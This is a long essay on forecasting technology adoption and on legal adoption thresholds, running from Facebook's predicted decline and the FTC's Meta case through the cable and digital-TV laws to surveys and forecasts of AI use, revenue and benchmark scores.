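Platforms keep most of their activity data private, so Cannarella and Spechler used weekly Google searches for a platform's name as a substitute. Their model's squared error on MySpace searches was 75% lower than the standard epidemic model's. They then fitted the model to Facebook searches, which had begun to decline after 2012. The best-fitting curve fell to 20% of its peak around the start of 2015, with a range from July 2014 to February 2016. They concluded more loosely that Facebook would lose 80% of its peak users between 2015 and 2017.

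The range of dates covers curves whose squared error was up to 15% above that of the best fit, and no probability is attached to it. The forecast also depended on about one year of falling searches. Cannarella and Spechler noted that without that year, a Facebook of constant size would also have been a possible solution. In the best fit, people who had left or refused to join made up about two in a million of the population at the start. That starting share was almost 400,000 times larger in the slowest acceptable decline than in the fastest, so the data barely constrained the process that was supposed to cause Facebook's decline.

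### Why it failed

Facebook had almost 1.2 billion users when the paper appeared, according to Planet Princeton's *Facebook Pokes Fun at Princeton, Debunks Study*. Losing 80% would have left it with about 240 million. Instead, it passed 2 billion monthly users in June 2017 and now has more than 3 billion, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025).

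Facebook's data scientists replied within days with a parody. The Register's *Facebook debunks Princeton's STUDY OF DOOM in epic comeback* (2014) reports that Mike Develin, Lada Adamic and Sean Taylor applied the same methods to Princeton. They projected that the university would lose half its undergraduates in four years and all of them by 2021, and that the world would run out of air by 2060. The parody showed how easily the method predicts a collapse, though Facebook had an obvious interest and the parody did not show that its users were staying.

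A more useful explanation is that people had changed how they reached the site. Planet Princeton points out that in Facebook's early days users often typed its name into Google, whereas by 2014 more than half of them were on mobile devices, where they could open the app. Search volume, like the count of internet hosts, was a good measure of adoption until people changed devices. Searches for Facebook overtook searches for MySpace around April 2008, the month Facebook reportedly overtook MySpace in worldwide traffic. Search volume would therefore have passed a test on the earlier data.

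Cannarella and Spechler also had only one example of a complete rise and fall, a platform that had died. Cooney, Prieto-Castrillo and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Analysis of Infectious-Recovery Epidemic Models for Membership Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, showed how much this choice mattered. They confirmed that the Princeton model always ends in complete abandonment, then changed it so that people who had left became willing to rejoin at a rate α. The share of active users then settles at α/ν, provided α is smaller than ν. With ν at 0.03 and α at values from 0 to 0.03, the curves were practically identical during the growth phase and separated only near the peak. Everyone eventually leaves when α is 0, half the population stays when it is 0.015, and everyone stays when it is 0.03.

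Early growth therefore can't show whether a platform will last, just as it can't show the ceiling of an S-curve. Cooney and colleagues also mention a related model that was fitted to two Chinese networks, Renren and Sina Weibo, and predicted a downturn for both. Renren did collapse, but Weibo grew to several times its earlier size.

### Forecasts based on counts of users

Using real user counts instead of searches did not by itself produce a good forecast. In *Quis pendit ipsa pretia*, Cauwels and Sornette (2011) examined whether investors were overvaluing Facebook, which was about to sell shares to the public. They used 15 user counts that the company had published, from 1 million in December 2004 to 750 million in July 2011. Exponential growth fitted the counts well until February 2010 and badly after that, so they took this as the start of the slowdown and fitted a logistic curve.

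The estimated ceiling was 840 million users, with upper limits of 1.11 billion at 80% confidence and 1.82 billion at 95%. Facebook passed the central estimate by the end of 2011, when almost 850 million people a month were using it. It passed the 80% limit by early 2014 and the 95% limit by 2017. It now has more than three and a half times as many users as the central estimate.

Cauwels and Sornette's last user count was 89% of their estimated ceiling, so Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb would have put the true ceiling within 20% of their estimate. The three-reading formula does little better. Facebook had 250 million users in July 2009, 500 million in July 2010 and 750 million in July 2011, which gives a ceiling of exactly 1 billion, a figure Facebook passed in October 2012. Yearly additions had stopped growing, which looked like the midpoint of an S-curve, but for more than a decade afterward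 growth was closer to a straight line than to the second half of an S-curve. Facebook added roughly 170 million users a year between the end of 2011 and early 2014, and an average of about 160 million a year from then to 2025.

Much of the growth came from places where few people had been online. The share of the world's population online doubled in the decade to 2020, and more than nine in ten Facebook users now live outside the United States. Cauwels and Sornette named obstacles to growth, including markets that Facebook couldn't enter and a limited number of devices. A logistic curve holds such limits fixed, but the number of people with a suitable device more than doubled.

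Bruno Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, avoided that problem in *Modeling and Predicting the Growth and Death of Membership-based Websites* (2013) by measuring each website's daily users as a share of everyone active on the internet. Ribeiro studied 22 sites, including both failures and successes, and used traffic data from the analytics company Alexa because he judged search volume "likely an unreliable proxy" for daily users.

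Ribeiro's model separates active members from inactive ones. Active members lapse at a rate b, and other active members draw them back at a rate a. If C is the share of internet users whom the site could ever attract, daily use eventually settles at C(1 − b/a) when b is less than a, and falls to zero otherwise. If b is half of a, for example, half of the potential audience stays active. Publicity can speed up early growth but can't sustain a site where b exceeds a.

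Ribeiro fitted the model to the first 25% to 60% of each record and tested it on most of the rest. In the data used for fitting, Facebook reached at most 37% of active internet users. Three of the four best fits forecast that it would level off at about 45%, which closely matched the test data, which ran to June 2013. The model also correctly predicted that the websites of Occupy Wall Street and two Tea Party groups would fade. Its forecasts for LinkedIn, the Huffington Post and a parenting forum were too low, although it correctly predicted that all three would survive.

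Ribeiro's forecast of Facebook is the best one published, but the site's share of the world's internet users kept rising after Ribeiro expected it to level off. By the company's own count, Facebook had 699 million daily users in June 2013, about a quarter of internet users, and 2.11 billion in December 2023, about two-fifths. Ribeiro's Alexa data left out smartphones, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, and this probably explains part of the difference. A more basic problem for regulators is that the model can identify a doomed site only after its daily use has started to fall. It can't tell a future Facebook from a future MySpace while the platform is still growing, which is when a legislature would be choosing a threshold.

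### Undoing the Instagram purchase

In 2012 Facebook bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched two years earlier, and in 2014 it bought the messaging service WhatsApp. American law requires companies to report large mergers in advance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approved both deals. At the end of 2020 the FTC sued to undo them, arguing that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had held a monopoly in "personal social networking" since 2011 and had kept it by buying its rivals. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first complaint in 2021, let an amended one proceed in 2022, and ruled for Meta in November 2025 after a trial of more than six weeks that year.

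The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly in 2025, not just in the past, because the law lets the agency seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" it. The court did not decide whether the purchases had harmed competition. The outcome depended on which apps competed with Meta's, and the FTC counted only Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. The table gives Meta's share when other apps are included. The figures that leave out YouTube come from the FTC's own expert.

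| Apps in the market besides Meta's | Measure | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | about 30% |
| Snapchat, MeWe and TikTok | Time spent | 54% |
| Snapchat, MeWe and TikTok | Monthly users | 59% |
| Snapchat, MeWe and TikTok | Daily users | 62% |

American courts have rarely found a monopoly when a company's market share was below about 65% or 70%. The judge preferred time spent to user counts because most people use several of these apps, and counting each person as one user of every app they use makes the apps look more equal than they are.

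TikTok came to the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by the start of 2025. Meta copied TikTok's feed, in which an algorithm selects short videos posted by strangers. Americans now spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends, and only 7% of their time on Instagram. In a sense, the kind of social network that Cannarella and Spechler modelled did fade, but Facebook kept its users by becoming a different kind of product. The judge remarked that the 2021 and 2022 rulings hadn't mentioned TikTok, which was Meta's fiercest competitor by the time of the trial.

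The suit failed mainly because the market had changed, and also because the monopoly had to exist at the time of trial. Meta's scale was not the obstacle, since a Meta with 80% of the market would have been easier to beat in court. The judge never considered remedies, so the case gives no evidence about whether Instagram could still be separated from the rest of the company.

The delay fits Collingridge's dilemma well. In 2012 the FTC could have tried to block Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which had 13 employees, but it had little evidence that Instagram would matter. By 2020 it had the evidence, but the case took another five years to reach judgment. I doubt a better adoption forecast would have helped much.

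Instagram had less than two years of data, too little to estimate where its growth would level off. The FTC also needed to know whether Instagram would become a rival to Facebook, which user counts can't show. A threshold written in 2012 could also have missed the later market, because a rule for services that connect friends might not have covered TikTok, whose users spend more than 70% of their time on its algorithmic feed.

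The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Law360 reports that in May the agency argued that the judge should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued. In October it again asked the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Even if the agency wins on timing, it will have to explain why TikTok, which had been in the United States for two years by the end of 2020, did not belong in the market.

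### Rules imposed after nearly everyone had joined

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, when more than four in five people in the EU were already online. Its main duties apply to organisations of any size, unlike the stricter platform duties that start at 45 million users. Companies need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. On the day the law took effect, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept the use of their data for advertising.

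In January 2023 the Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, fined it €390 million and ordered it to find another legal basis for its advertising. That November, Meta began offering Europeans a choice between agreeing to personalised advertising and paying for a version without ads. It took five and a half years for a rule already in force to change the company's main business practice. Legal argument and slow procedure caused most of the delay, and they would have taken about as long if Meta had had fewer users.

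The change had little effect on what users did. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, fewer than 0.01% of them chose the ad-free versions, which cost €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 in the apps. The judge read this as a sign that people don't mind Meta's ads very much. It may also mean few people will pay for something they are used to getting free. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate competition law, finding that it had not offered users a proper choice.

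Australia went further and, since December 2025, has required platforms to take steps to prevent children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can be fined up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million) for systematic failures. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 around the start of the ban and again in March and April 2026. The table shows the results, as reported in Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

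| Children surveyed who | Around the start of the ban | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| had an account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |

The number of children with accounts had fallen by about a fifth, but the number using the platforms had fallen by only about a twentieth. Most children who had accounts before the ban had kept them or opened new ones. The law restricts accounts, so a platform doesn't necessarily break it when a child watches videos without logging in. The first row is therefore the better measure of compliance, and the second shows how far the ban is from keeping children off the platforms.

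The follow-up covered 803 children, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, which gives each percentage a margin of error of roughly three points. The fall in accounts is much larger than this margin, but the fall in use is less certain. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports statistically significant falls in accounts on YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. A separate university study found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*.

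The platforms have urged caution about such early data (iTnews, *Social media firms urge caution on early Australia under-16 ban data*). The children may also have moved elsewhere. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports that nearly 22% were on Pinterest, although their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly.

High adoption probably makes the ban harder to enforce, because a child whose friends are all on a platform has a strong reason to get around the rules. But age limits were weak long before social media reached saturation. Most large platforms already had a minimum age of 13, largely because of a 1998 American children's privacy law, and children got around it by entering a false date of birth. The platforms are few and easy to fine, but the ban requires them to identify underage users among millions, which they have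 never done reliably.

The regulator blames the platforms for failing to use effective age checks, and in March it said it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. If the platforms can do better but have chosen not to, larger penalties may work. The current maximum fine equals about two hours of Meta's worldwide advertising revenue, and the government announced plans in June 2026 to double it. If children still get through the best checks available, this kind of control may be infeasible with any measures the authorities would accept. Opponents have also challenged the legal power itself, and court hearings are set for November 2026.

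## Two US laws that waited for an adoption number

Congress has at least twice written an adoption threshold into law years before anyone could know whether the technology would reach it. Under the Cable Communications Policy Act of 1984, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would gain new powers once enough households subscribed to cable television. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 set an end date for analogue broadcasting, but allowed stations to continue past it until enough households could receive digital signals. Both thresholds ran into trouble, much of it over how to count households. The FCC has never declared the cable threshold met, and Congress dropped the digital one almost eleven months before it was due to apply.

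### The cable test

The 1984 Act deregulated much of the cable industry. It made cable companies lease some channels to outside programmers but did not let the FCC set maximum prices or terms for the leases. Ruane (2008), in *A Legal Analysis of the "70/70" Provision*, explains that section 612(g) was meant to give the FCC more room to write leasing rules as cable reached more people.

The FCC could make "any additional rules necessary to provide diversity of information sources" once cable systems with at least 36 channels were available to 70% of American households and 70% of the households with access subscribed.

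By 2007 everyone agreed that cable had met the first condition, but they disagreed about the second. The FCC's *Thirteenth Annual Report* (2009) puts the figure for the first at 85% of households. That autumn the FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, a critic of cable prices, circulated a draft report that found the second condition met as well, using figures from Warren Communications News, a trade publisher. Hemingway's *Hot Numbers* gives Warren's counts as 67.16 million subscribers and 94.18 million homes passed (homes that could subscribe because a cable line already reached them), or about 71%. The FCC's final report has slightly lower counts and almost the same percentage. The table compares that percentage with the other estimates in the final report.

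| Source | Subscribers, millions | Homes passed, millions | Share subscribing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Rose, for the Media Access Project, a campaign group | 86.0 | 110.9 | 77.5% |
| Consumer groups | 63 | 88 | 71.6% |
| Warren | 66.7 | 93.4 | 71.4% |
| Kagan, a market research firm | 65.3 | 111.8 | 58.4% |
| FCC survey of cable prices | not given | not given | 56.3% |
| Annual returns from cable systems to the FCC | not given | not given | 54% |

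Warren and Kagan nearly agreed on the number of subscribers, but their counts of homes passed differed by 18 million. Dividing Warren's subscriber count by Kagan's count of homes gives 60%, while dividing Kagan's subscriber count by Warren's count of homes gives 69.9%, just under the 70% threshold.

Neither count of homes was sound. Kagan's figure should be higher because it included systems of every size, while Section 612(g) covers only those with 36 or more channels. But small systems can't explain a gap of 18 million, because they would have had to run lines to 18 million homes without signing up any. Kagan's 2007 estimate of 113.6 million homes passed also exceeded the Census Bureau's count of all American households, which was 109.5 million.

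Warren's count of homes passed was probably too low, because many operators did not give the firm that figure. If Warren had missed 1.9 million homes, or 2% of its total, but no subscribers, the true share would have been under 70%. Hemingway reports that Dan Warren did not know what the FCC wanted the figures for, and that if he had, he would have warned the agency that it had to "fill in the blanks" left by systems that hadn't answered the survey.

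Warren's earlier figures also cast doubt on its 71.4%. *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin* reports that Warren had put the share at 68.9% in two successive annual reports and 67.8% in the next. The number of subscribers was barely changing when the share rose to 71.4%, so the rise seems more likely to come from a difference in which operators replied than from a surge in subscriptions.

Martin still had a reasonable case for using Warren's data. Warren was the only commercial source that separated out systems with 36 or more channels, as the law required, and it had data on 96% of subscribers. He dismissed the FCC's figures as small samples because the annual returns covered only about 1,100 of 7,634 systems. Adelstein replied in *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein* that those systems served more than 50 million subscribers, over three-quarters of the total.

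Adelstein wanted the FCC to have the new powers, but voted against finding that the test had been met. He and another commissioner, Robert McDowell, complained that they had received the 54% figure only after 7 p.m. the evening before the vote. A majority refused to support the draft, and the FCC instead ordered every cable operator to report its subscribers and homes passed within 60 days. It published the report in January 2009, 14 months after adopting it. Next TV's *FCC Releases Text of Video Competition Report* says the report concluded that cable had not met the test, but the report's text leaves the question open. Next TV's *Kevin Martin Slammed In House Report* says that investigators for a House committee had by then accused Martin of manipulating the report's findings.

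The choice of denominator caused a second problem that a better survey could not have fixed. The law measured subscribers as a share of homes passed, a number that grows whenever a cable company extends its lines. By Kagan's figures, operators reached 5.8 million more homes between 2003 and mid-2006 while losing 0.7 million subscribers, so the share fell from 62.3% to 58.4%, mostly because of the extra homes.

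The two 70% conditions together require at least 49% of households to subscribe. If Congress had instead written that 49% threshold into the law, cable would have passed it in 2006 on both rival datasets. Cable had 58% of households on Kagan's figures, which include the smaller systems, and Warren's subscribers came to 61% of the Census household count.

### What the cable trigger would have done

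In 1992, before the adoption number was reached, Congress gave the FCC direct authority over leasing prices, terms and disputes, the powers the 1984 House report had expected section 612(g) to supply. Congress left section 612(g) in place, and by 2007 nobody was sure what more the section would allow.

Phone companies, satellite firms and campaigners argued that "any additional rules" meant any rule that promoted diversity, including limits on the size of cable companies. The cable industry argued that it meant only rules about leased channels. Ruane thought a court would probably agree with the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *FCC may find it has the power to reregulate cable* reported that Martin might also use the section to make companies sell channels individually. These possible consequences gave each side good reason to fight over a percentage point.

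Modern satellite television arrived in 1994, and by June 2006 it had 28 million American households, 29% of all pay-television subscribers. Satellite companies don't count as cable systems, so each customer who switched from cable to satellite moved cable further from its threshold. Overall, 87% of homes with a television paid for some kind of multichannel service, and a law about dependence on pay television might have applied at that point. But Congress in 1984 had worried about a single local cable company controlling what people could watch, and *Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell* notes that most people by then had at least three providers to choose from.

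Cable never recovered the lost ground. Kagan had projected in 2006 that the number of subscribers would rise every year for a decade, but it fell by more than 10 million.

### The digital television test

The digital test, by contrast, was meant to finish a change that the government had already ordered. Digital broadcasting fits more programmes into the same radio spectrum than analogue. Each station received a free second channel so that it could broadcast in both forms for a while, and later had to give one channel back. Congress wanted the returned spectrum for police and fire services and for auction to wireless companies.

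The 1997 Act required stations to stop analogue broadcasts by 31 December 2006. However, the FCC had to grant an extension to any station that asked for one if fewer than 85% of households in its market could receive digital television, if a major network's station there had not started digital broadcasts, or if converters for old sets were not generally available. *Digital Broadcast Television Transition* (Goldstein, 2005) summarised the deadline to Congress as the end of 2006 or 85% of households, "whichever is later".

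RCR Wireless' *CBO Forecasts Digital TV Will Be Delayed* reports that in 1999 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the costs of legislation, expected most markets to miss the 2006 deadline. The history of video recorders also suggested that the nine years allowed by the 1997 Act were too few. VHS recorders went on sale in 1976, but video recorders did not reach 85% of American homes until 1995, according to TV Technology's *Transitions*.

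In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Additional Federal Efforts Could Help Advance Digital Television Transition* that sales of digital sets had grown from 14,000 in 1998 to 1.5 million in 2001. This was still under 5% of all sets sold that year, and most of the digital ones could not receive a digital broadcast without a separate tuner. Digital sets sold for over $1,800 on average. Americans owned around 250 million older sets, which lasted about ten years on average, and 40% of the 1,000 households surveyed had never heard of the changeover.

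The rule also gave the companies involved little reason to hurry. More than two-thirds of households got their television through cable, and they counted towards the 85% only if they had their own digital receiver or their cable company carried a digital channel from every digital broadcaster in the market. No large cable company planned to carry all those channels, because they would use up scarce capacity and few customers could watch them. Cable companies would carry the digital channels once analogue broadcasting ended, but it would not end until more cable companies carried them. Broadcasters also gained from the delay, since they kept two channels. This was the reverse of Collingridge's hedging circle, because a threshold based on expected growth helped to slow that growth.

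Five years after the law passed, the FCC had also not defined a "market", chosen a way to measure adoption or decided whether a cable subscriber without a digital set counted. Its officials told GAO that these questions were not urgent because adoption was still so low.

In 2004 FCC staff proposed moving the deadline to 2009 and requiring cable and satellite companies to carry the digital signals, according to the Congressional Research Service, which writes briefings for Congress. The companies could convert the signals so that customers could watch them on old sets, and those customers would then count towards the 85%. The FCC estimated that about 85% of homes with a television subscribed to cable or satellite, though GAO's survey suggested a figure nearer 79%. On the FCC's estimate, the country as a whole could have met the threshold without any household buying a digital set. Broadcasters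 objected that the plan would remove people's reason to buy one.

### A date replaces the threshold

By February 2005 Goldstein, a GAO director, thought it unlikely that enough households would have digital equipment by the end of 2006. About 21 million homes received television only through an aerial, and nearly half of them had incomes under $30,000. He estimated that subsidising converter boxes for these homes would cost the government between $460 million and $2 billion, depending on the price of the boxes and whether richer households qualified. If cable and satellite customers also needed new equipment, the cost could exceed $10 billion.

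In the *Digital Television Transition and Public Safety Act of 2005*, which the president signed in February 2006, Congress moved the deadline to a fixed date, 17 February 2009, and removed the 85% test. Each household could ask for two $40 coupons towards converter boxes. About half of American households owned a digital television by the end of 2007.

Congress postponed the new deadline too, by just under four months, after the coupon programme ran short of money in the last weeks. Prieger and Miller (2010), in *The Broadcasters' Transition Date Roulette*, record that the last full-power stations stopped analogue broadcasts on 12 June 2009. Under the old rule, stations could have kept renewing their extensions as long as their markets stayed below 85%.

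Knowing the date helped households, shops and cable companies prepare, but it wasn't the only factor. The FCC had also required nearly all new sets to include a digital tuner by July 2007, and prices had more than halved since 2001. Berlin, which finished its own changeover in 2003, had similarly combined a widely publicised date with public education and subsidies for poorer households.

### Thresholds near the ceiling

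Both laws set a threshold close to the ceiling where growth could be expected to stop, which is where errors about the ceiling matter most. The table shows when a logistic S-curve reaches 30% and 85% of households under four ceilings. The curve has a growth rate of 0.3 a year and the same midpoint date in each case.

| Ceiling | Reaches 30% of households | Reaches 85% of households |
|---|---|---|
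| 100% | 2.8 years before the midpoint | 5.8 years after |
| 90% | 2.3 years before | 9.4 years after |
| 86% | 2.1 years before | 14.8 years after |
| 84% | 2.0 years before | never |

A forecaster who can't tell whether adoption will level off at 84% or 100% can still predict when it will reach 30% to within a year, but can't say whether it will ever reach 85%. Measurement errors also shift a trigger's date more when the trigger is near the ceiling. With a ceiling of 90%, adoption grows by 6 points a year when it is at 30%, but by only 1.4 points a year at 85%. A survey that reads 3 points too low would delay a 30% trigger by about six months and an 85% trigger by more than three years, because growth keeps slowing as adoption nears the ceiling.

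The cable law provides a rough control for this because it set a 70% threshold for both availability and subscription. Cable companies could eventually run lines past nearly every home, so 70% availability was well below the ceiling, and estimates of 85% and 99% led to the same conclusion. Estimates of the share subscribing ranged from 54% to 77.5%, depending on the source, so flaws in the data became legal questions about whether the threshold had been met.

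### Who counts, and who gains from waiting

In both cases, companies with an interest in the result influenced the number. Cable operators held the best data on their own subscribers and benefited from a low figure. The Media Access Project noticed that the industry association had cut the 2005 total on its website from 73.2 million subscribers to 65.4 million within a few months, without explanation. The FCC ordered the operators to file their figures, with penalties for lying, but only after 23 years and in the middle of the dispute.

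The European Union's rule for large platforms works better here because it requires the platforms to publish their own user numbers regularly. Shein's count was already public when the Commission acted. A company could still understate its user count, but the law specifies whose count applies and when it is due.

Legislators would do best to settle the definitions while adoption is low. The FCC put off its questions about digital television because adoption was low, which seems backwards. In 2002 few companies could be sure which definition would suit them, but by 2004 everyone could work out whether each definition would put adoption above or below 85%.

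The phrase "whichever is later" did the most damage. It meant that analogue broadcasting would end only when both conditions were met, and broadcasters, who gained from delay, had some control over the slower one. With "whichever is earlier" instead, the same date and threshold would have ended analogue broadcasting by 2006 at the latest. Section 612(g) had no date, so it could go unused indefinitely without Congress deciding anything.

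There was a serious argument for the digital threshold, though. If stations had stopped analogue broadcasts at exactly 85%, nearly 16 million households would have lost some or all of their local channels until they bought new equipment. Many angry viewers had recently written to Congress when court rulings threatened to cut off certain network channels for about 2 million satellite customers. Worry about viewers losing channels also led to the 2009 postponement. But the threshold was an expensive way to protect these viewers. Goldstein estimated that subsidising converters for homes with only an aerial would cost at most $2 billion, while the government's main auction of the returned spectrum, in 2008, raised about $19 billion.

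Other countries also set dates for ending analogue broadcasts. Britain's government first promised to wait until 95% of households could receive digital television, then replaced this with a region-by-region timetable that ended in 2012. Japan set a date from the start, based on a forecast. Officials took the average life of a television, eight years, allowed for the expected fall in prices, and chose 2011. Japan ended analogue broadcasts that July, except in three prefectures still recovering from the March earthquake, where they ended in 2012.

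The technology Japan's planners were forecasting would replace an existing one, so they had a good idea of how widely it could be adopted. American forecasters had the same advantage. The CBO correctly predicted in 1999 that adoption would miss the 2006 target, but Congress took more than six years to change the law.

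## Forecasts of AI's spread, scored against what happened

Published measures of AI use in the United States differ by far more than the rival counts of cable subscribers did. Most of the figures in the table come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming question about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 every quarter. They ask about generative AI, programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request.

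| Measure | Latest US figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 62% | May 2026 |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use it every week | about 55% | May 2026 |
| Adults aged 18–64 who use it every day | about 15% | May 2026 |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39% | Spring 2026 |
| Work hours in which it helps | 6.3% | Spring 2026 |
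| Work hours it saves | 2.2% | Spring 2026 |
| Firms that use AI of any kind | about 25% | Late 2026 |

The first and fourth figures are from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The weekly and daily figures follow from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which reports that nearly 90% of users use these tools weekly and a quarter use them daily. Daily users are therefore only about 15% of adults. The next three rows are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, and the last is a Census Bureau figure that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

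None of these rows measures how many people have ever tried AI. The survey asks "Do you use Generative AI?" (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*), so someone who tried it once could answer either way. In the spring of 2025, 52% answered yes. A Pew Research Center survey published that June found that 34% of adults had ever used ChatGPT, but it covered only one product and included people over 64, who use AI less.

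### Why the surveys disagree

Small changes in a poll question can change the answer a lot. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reported two results from the same firm's polls of registered voters. About 57% said they had used at least one AI tool in the past week, but only 39% said they used AI tools once or twice a week or more. People may forget occasional use when they describe their habits, or may have used AI that week without using it regularly.

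In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about use in "any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives growth figures that imply just under 10% of firms used AI in September 2025. By the end of the year, the figure was about 18%. Among manufacturers, the change of question raised the figure from under 5% to about 12%. A trigger set at 15% of firms would have fired that winter, largely because of the new wording.

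Survey results depend as much on whether they count firms or workers as on how the question is worded. In November 2025 executives' answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey implied that 78% of American workers worked at firms that used AI. This is compatible with 18% of firms using AI, because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. Surveys of executives also generally produce high figures. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses said they used AI. Allen suggests that executives may now feel pressure to report using AI as an efficiency measure.

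Surveys of individuals disagree too. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* found that about one in five respondents used AI in their professional lives. That figure is a share of everyone surveyed, probably including people without jobs, which may explain part of the difference from the 45% in the table. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that one recent survey found use at work falling, while both Gallup and Bick, Blandin and Deming found it rising.

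Surveys agree better on daily use of AI than on use in general. In autumn 2025, 12% of workers in Gallup's survey used AI daily, according to The Independent. In the Real-Time Population Survey that November, 12% had used it daily in the previous week. One match is weak evidence, but "daily" leaves respondents less to interpret than "use" does. Gallup's daily figure has since reached 16%, according to its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

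### Work hours: too low

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy who make monthly forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert expected AI to assist in 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% by 2030. Unlike the American cable law, the terms of the panel's question, which *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* reproduces from a prediction market, specified in advance that a named study, or a similar one chosen by a panel, would settle it.

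The result for 2025 was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The forecast was therefore about 30% too low, even though the experts made it in the second half of 2025. The FRED Blog's series was already at 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024. The experts may have been working from lower figures, because an early version of the survey gave a range of 0.5% to 3.5%.

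The 2027 forecast looks better. The share rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in seven quarters. If it keeps rising by the same number of points a year, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage a year, it will be about 9% and then 19%. The experts' 18% for 2030 therefore depends on percentage growth continuing at about this rate for four more years. The 2027 result will be little help in judging whether it will, because the two projections are only about a point apart that year.

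### Users: too high

OpenAI aimed to have one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and neared that number about seven months late. The target looked accurate for much of the year. Epoch AI found that weekly users rose from under 400 million in January to nearly 800 million in August, or roughly 50 million a month. At that rate, the total would have reached about a billion in December, but growth seems to have slowed.

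The slowdown affected ChatGPT more than chatbots as a whole. Between August and November 2025, monthly users of Google's Gemini grew by about 30%, against 5% for ChatGPT, and Epoch AI judged that worldwide growth in users was more or less on trend. Some rules, such as the EU's threshold of 45 million users, count each service separately, so a forecaster could correctly predict how many people will use chatbots and still misjudge which company will reach the threshold.

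OpenAI's target isn't quite a forecast either, since ambitious targets help companies raise money and motivate staff. The panel's experts didn't have those reasons to aim high.

### Revenue and ability: mostly too low

In October 2026 Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for the expert panel, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that nearly everyone had forecast too low. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, were furthest off. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.

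Todd's own forecasts of AI's abilities were also too low. One was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% that September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

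Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours Todd's conclusion, because a forecast for December 2026 that is too low can be proved wrong in July, but one that is too high can't be until December. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies could still turn out to be too high, as Todd concedes.

Forecasts whose deadline has passed give a fairer test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with results at the end of 2025. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the forecast was 20 points too low. These forecasts still tended to be too low, but by much less than the examples from 2026.

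At least one well-known forecast overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating all coding and then becoming superintelligent within a single year. Its lead writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75%. But the scenario greatly underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

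| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for weekly ChatGPT users | 1 billion by end of 2025 | Neared it about seven months late | Too high |
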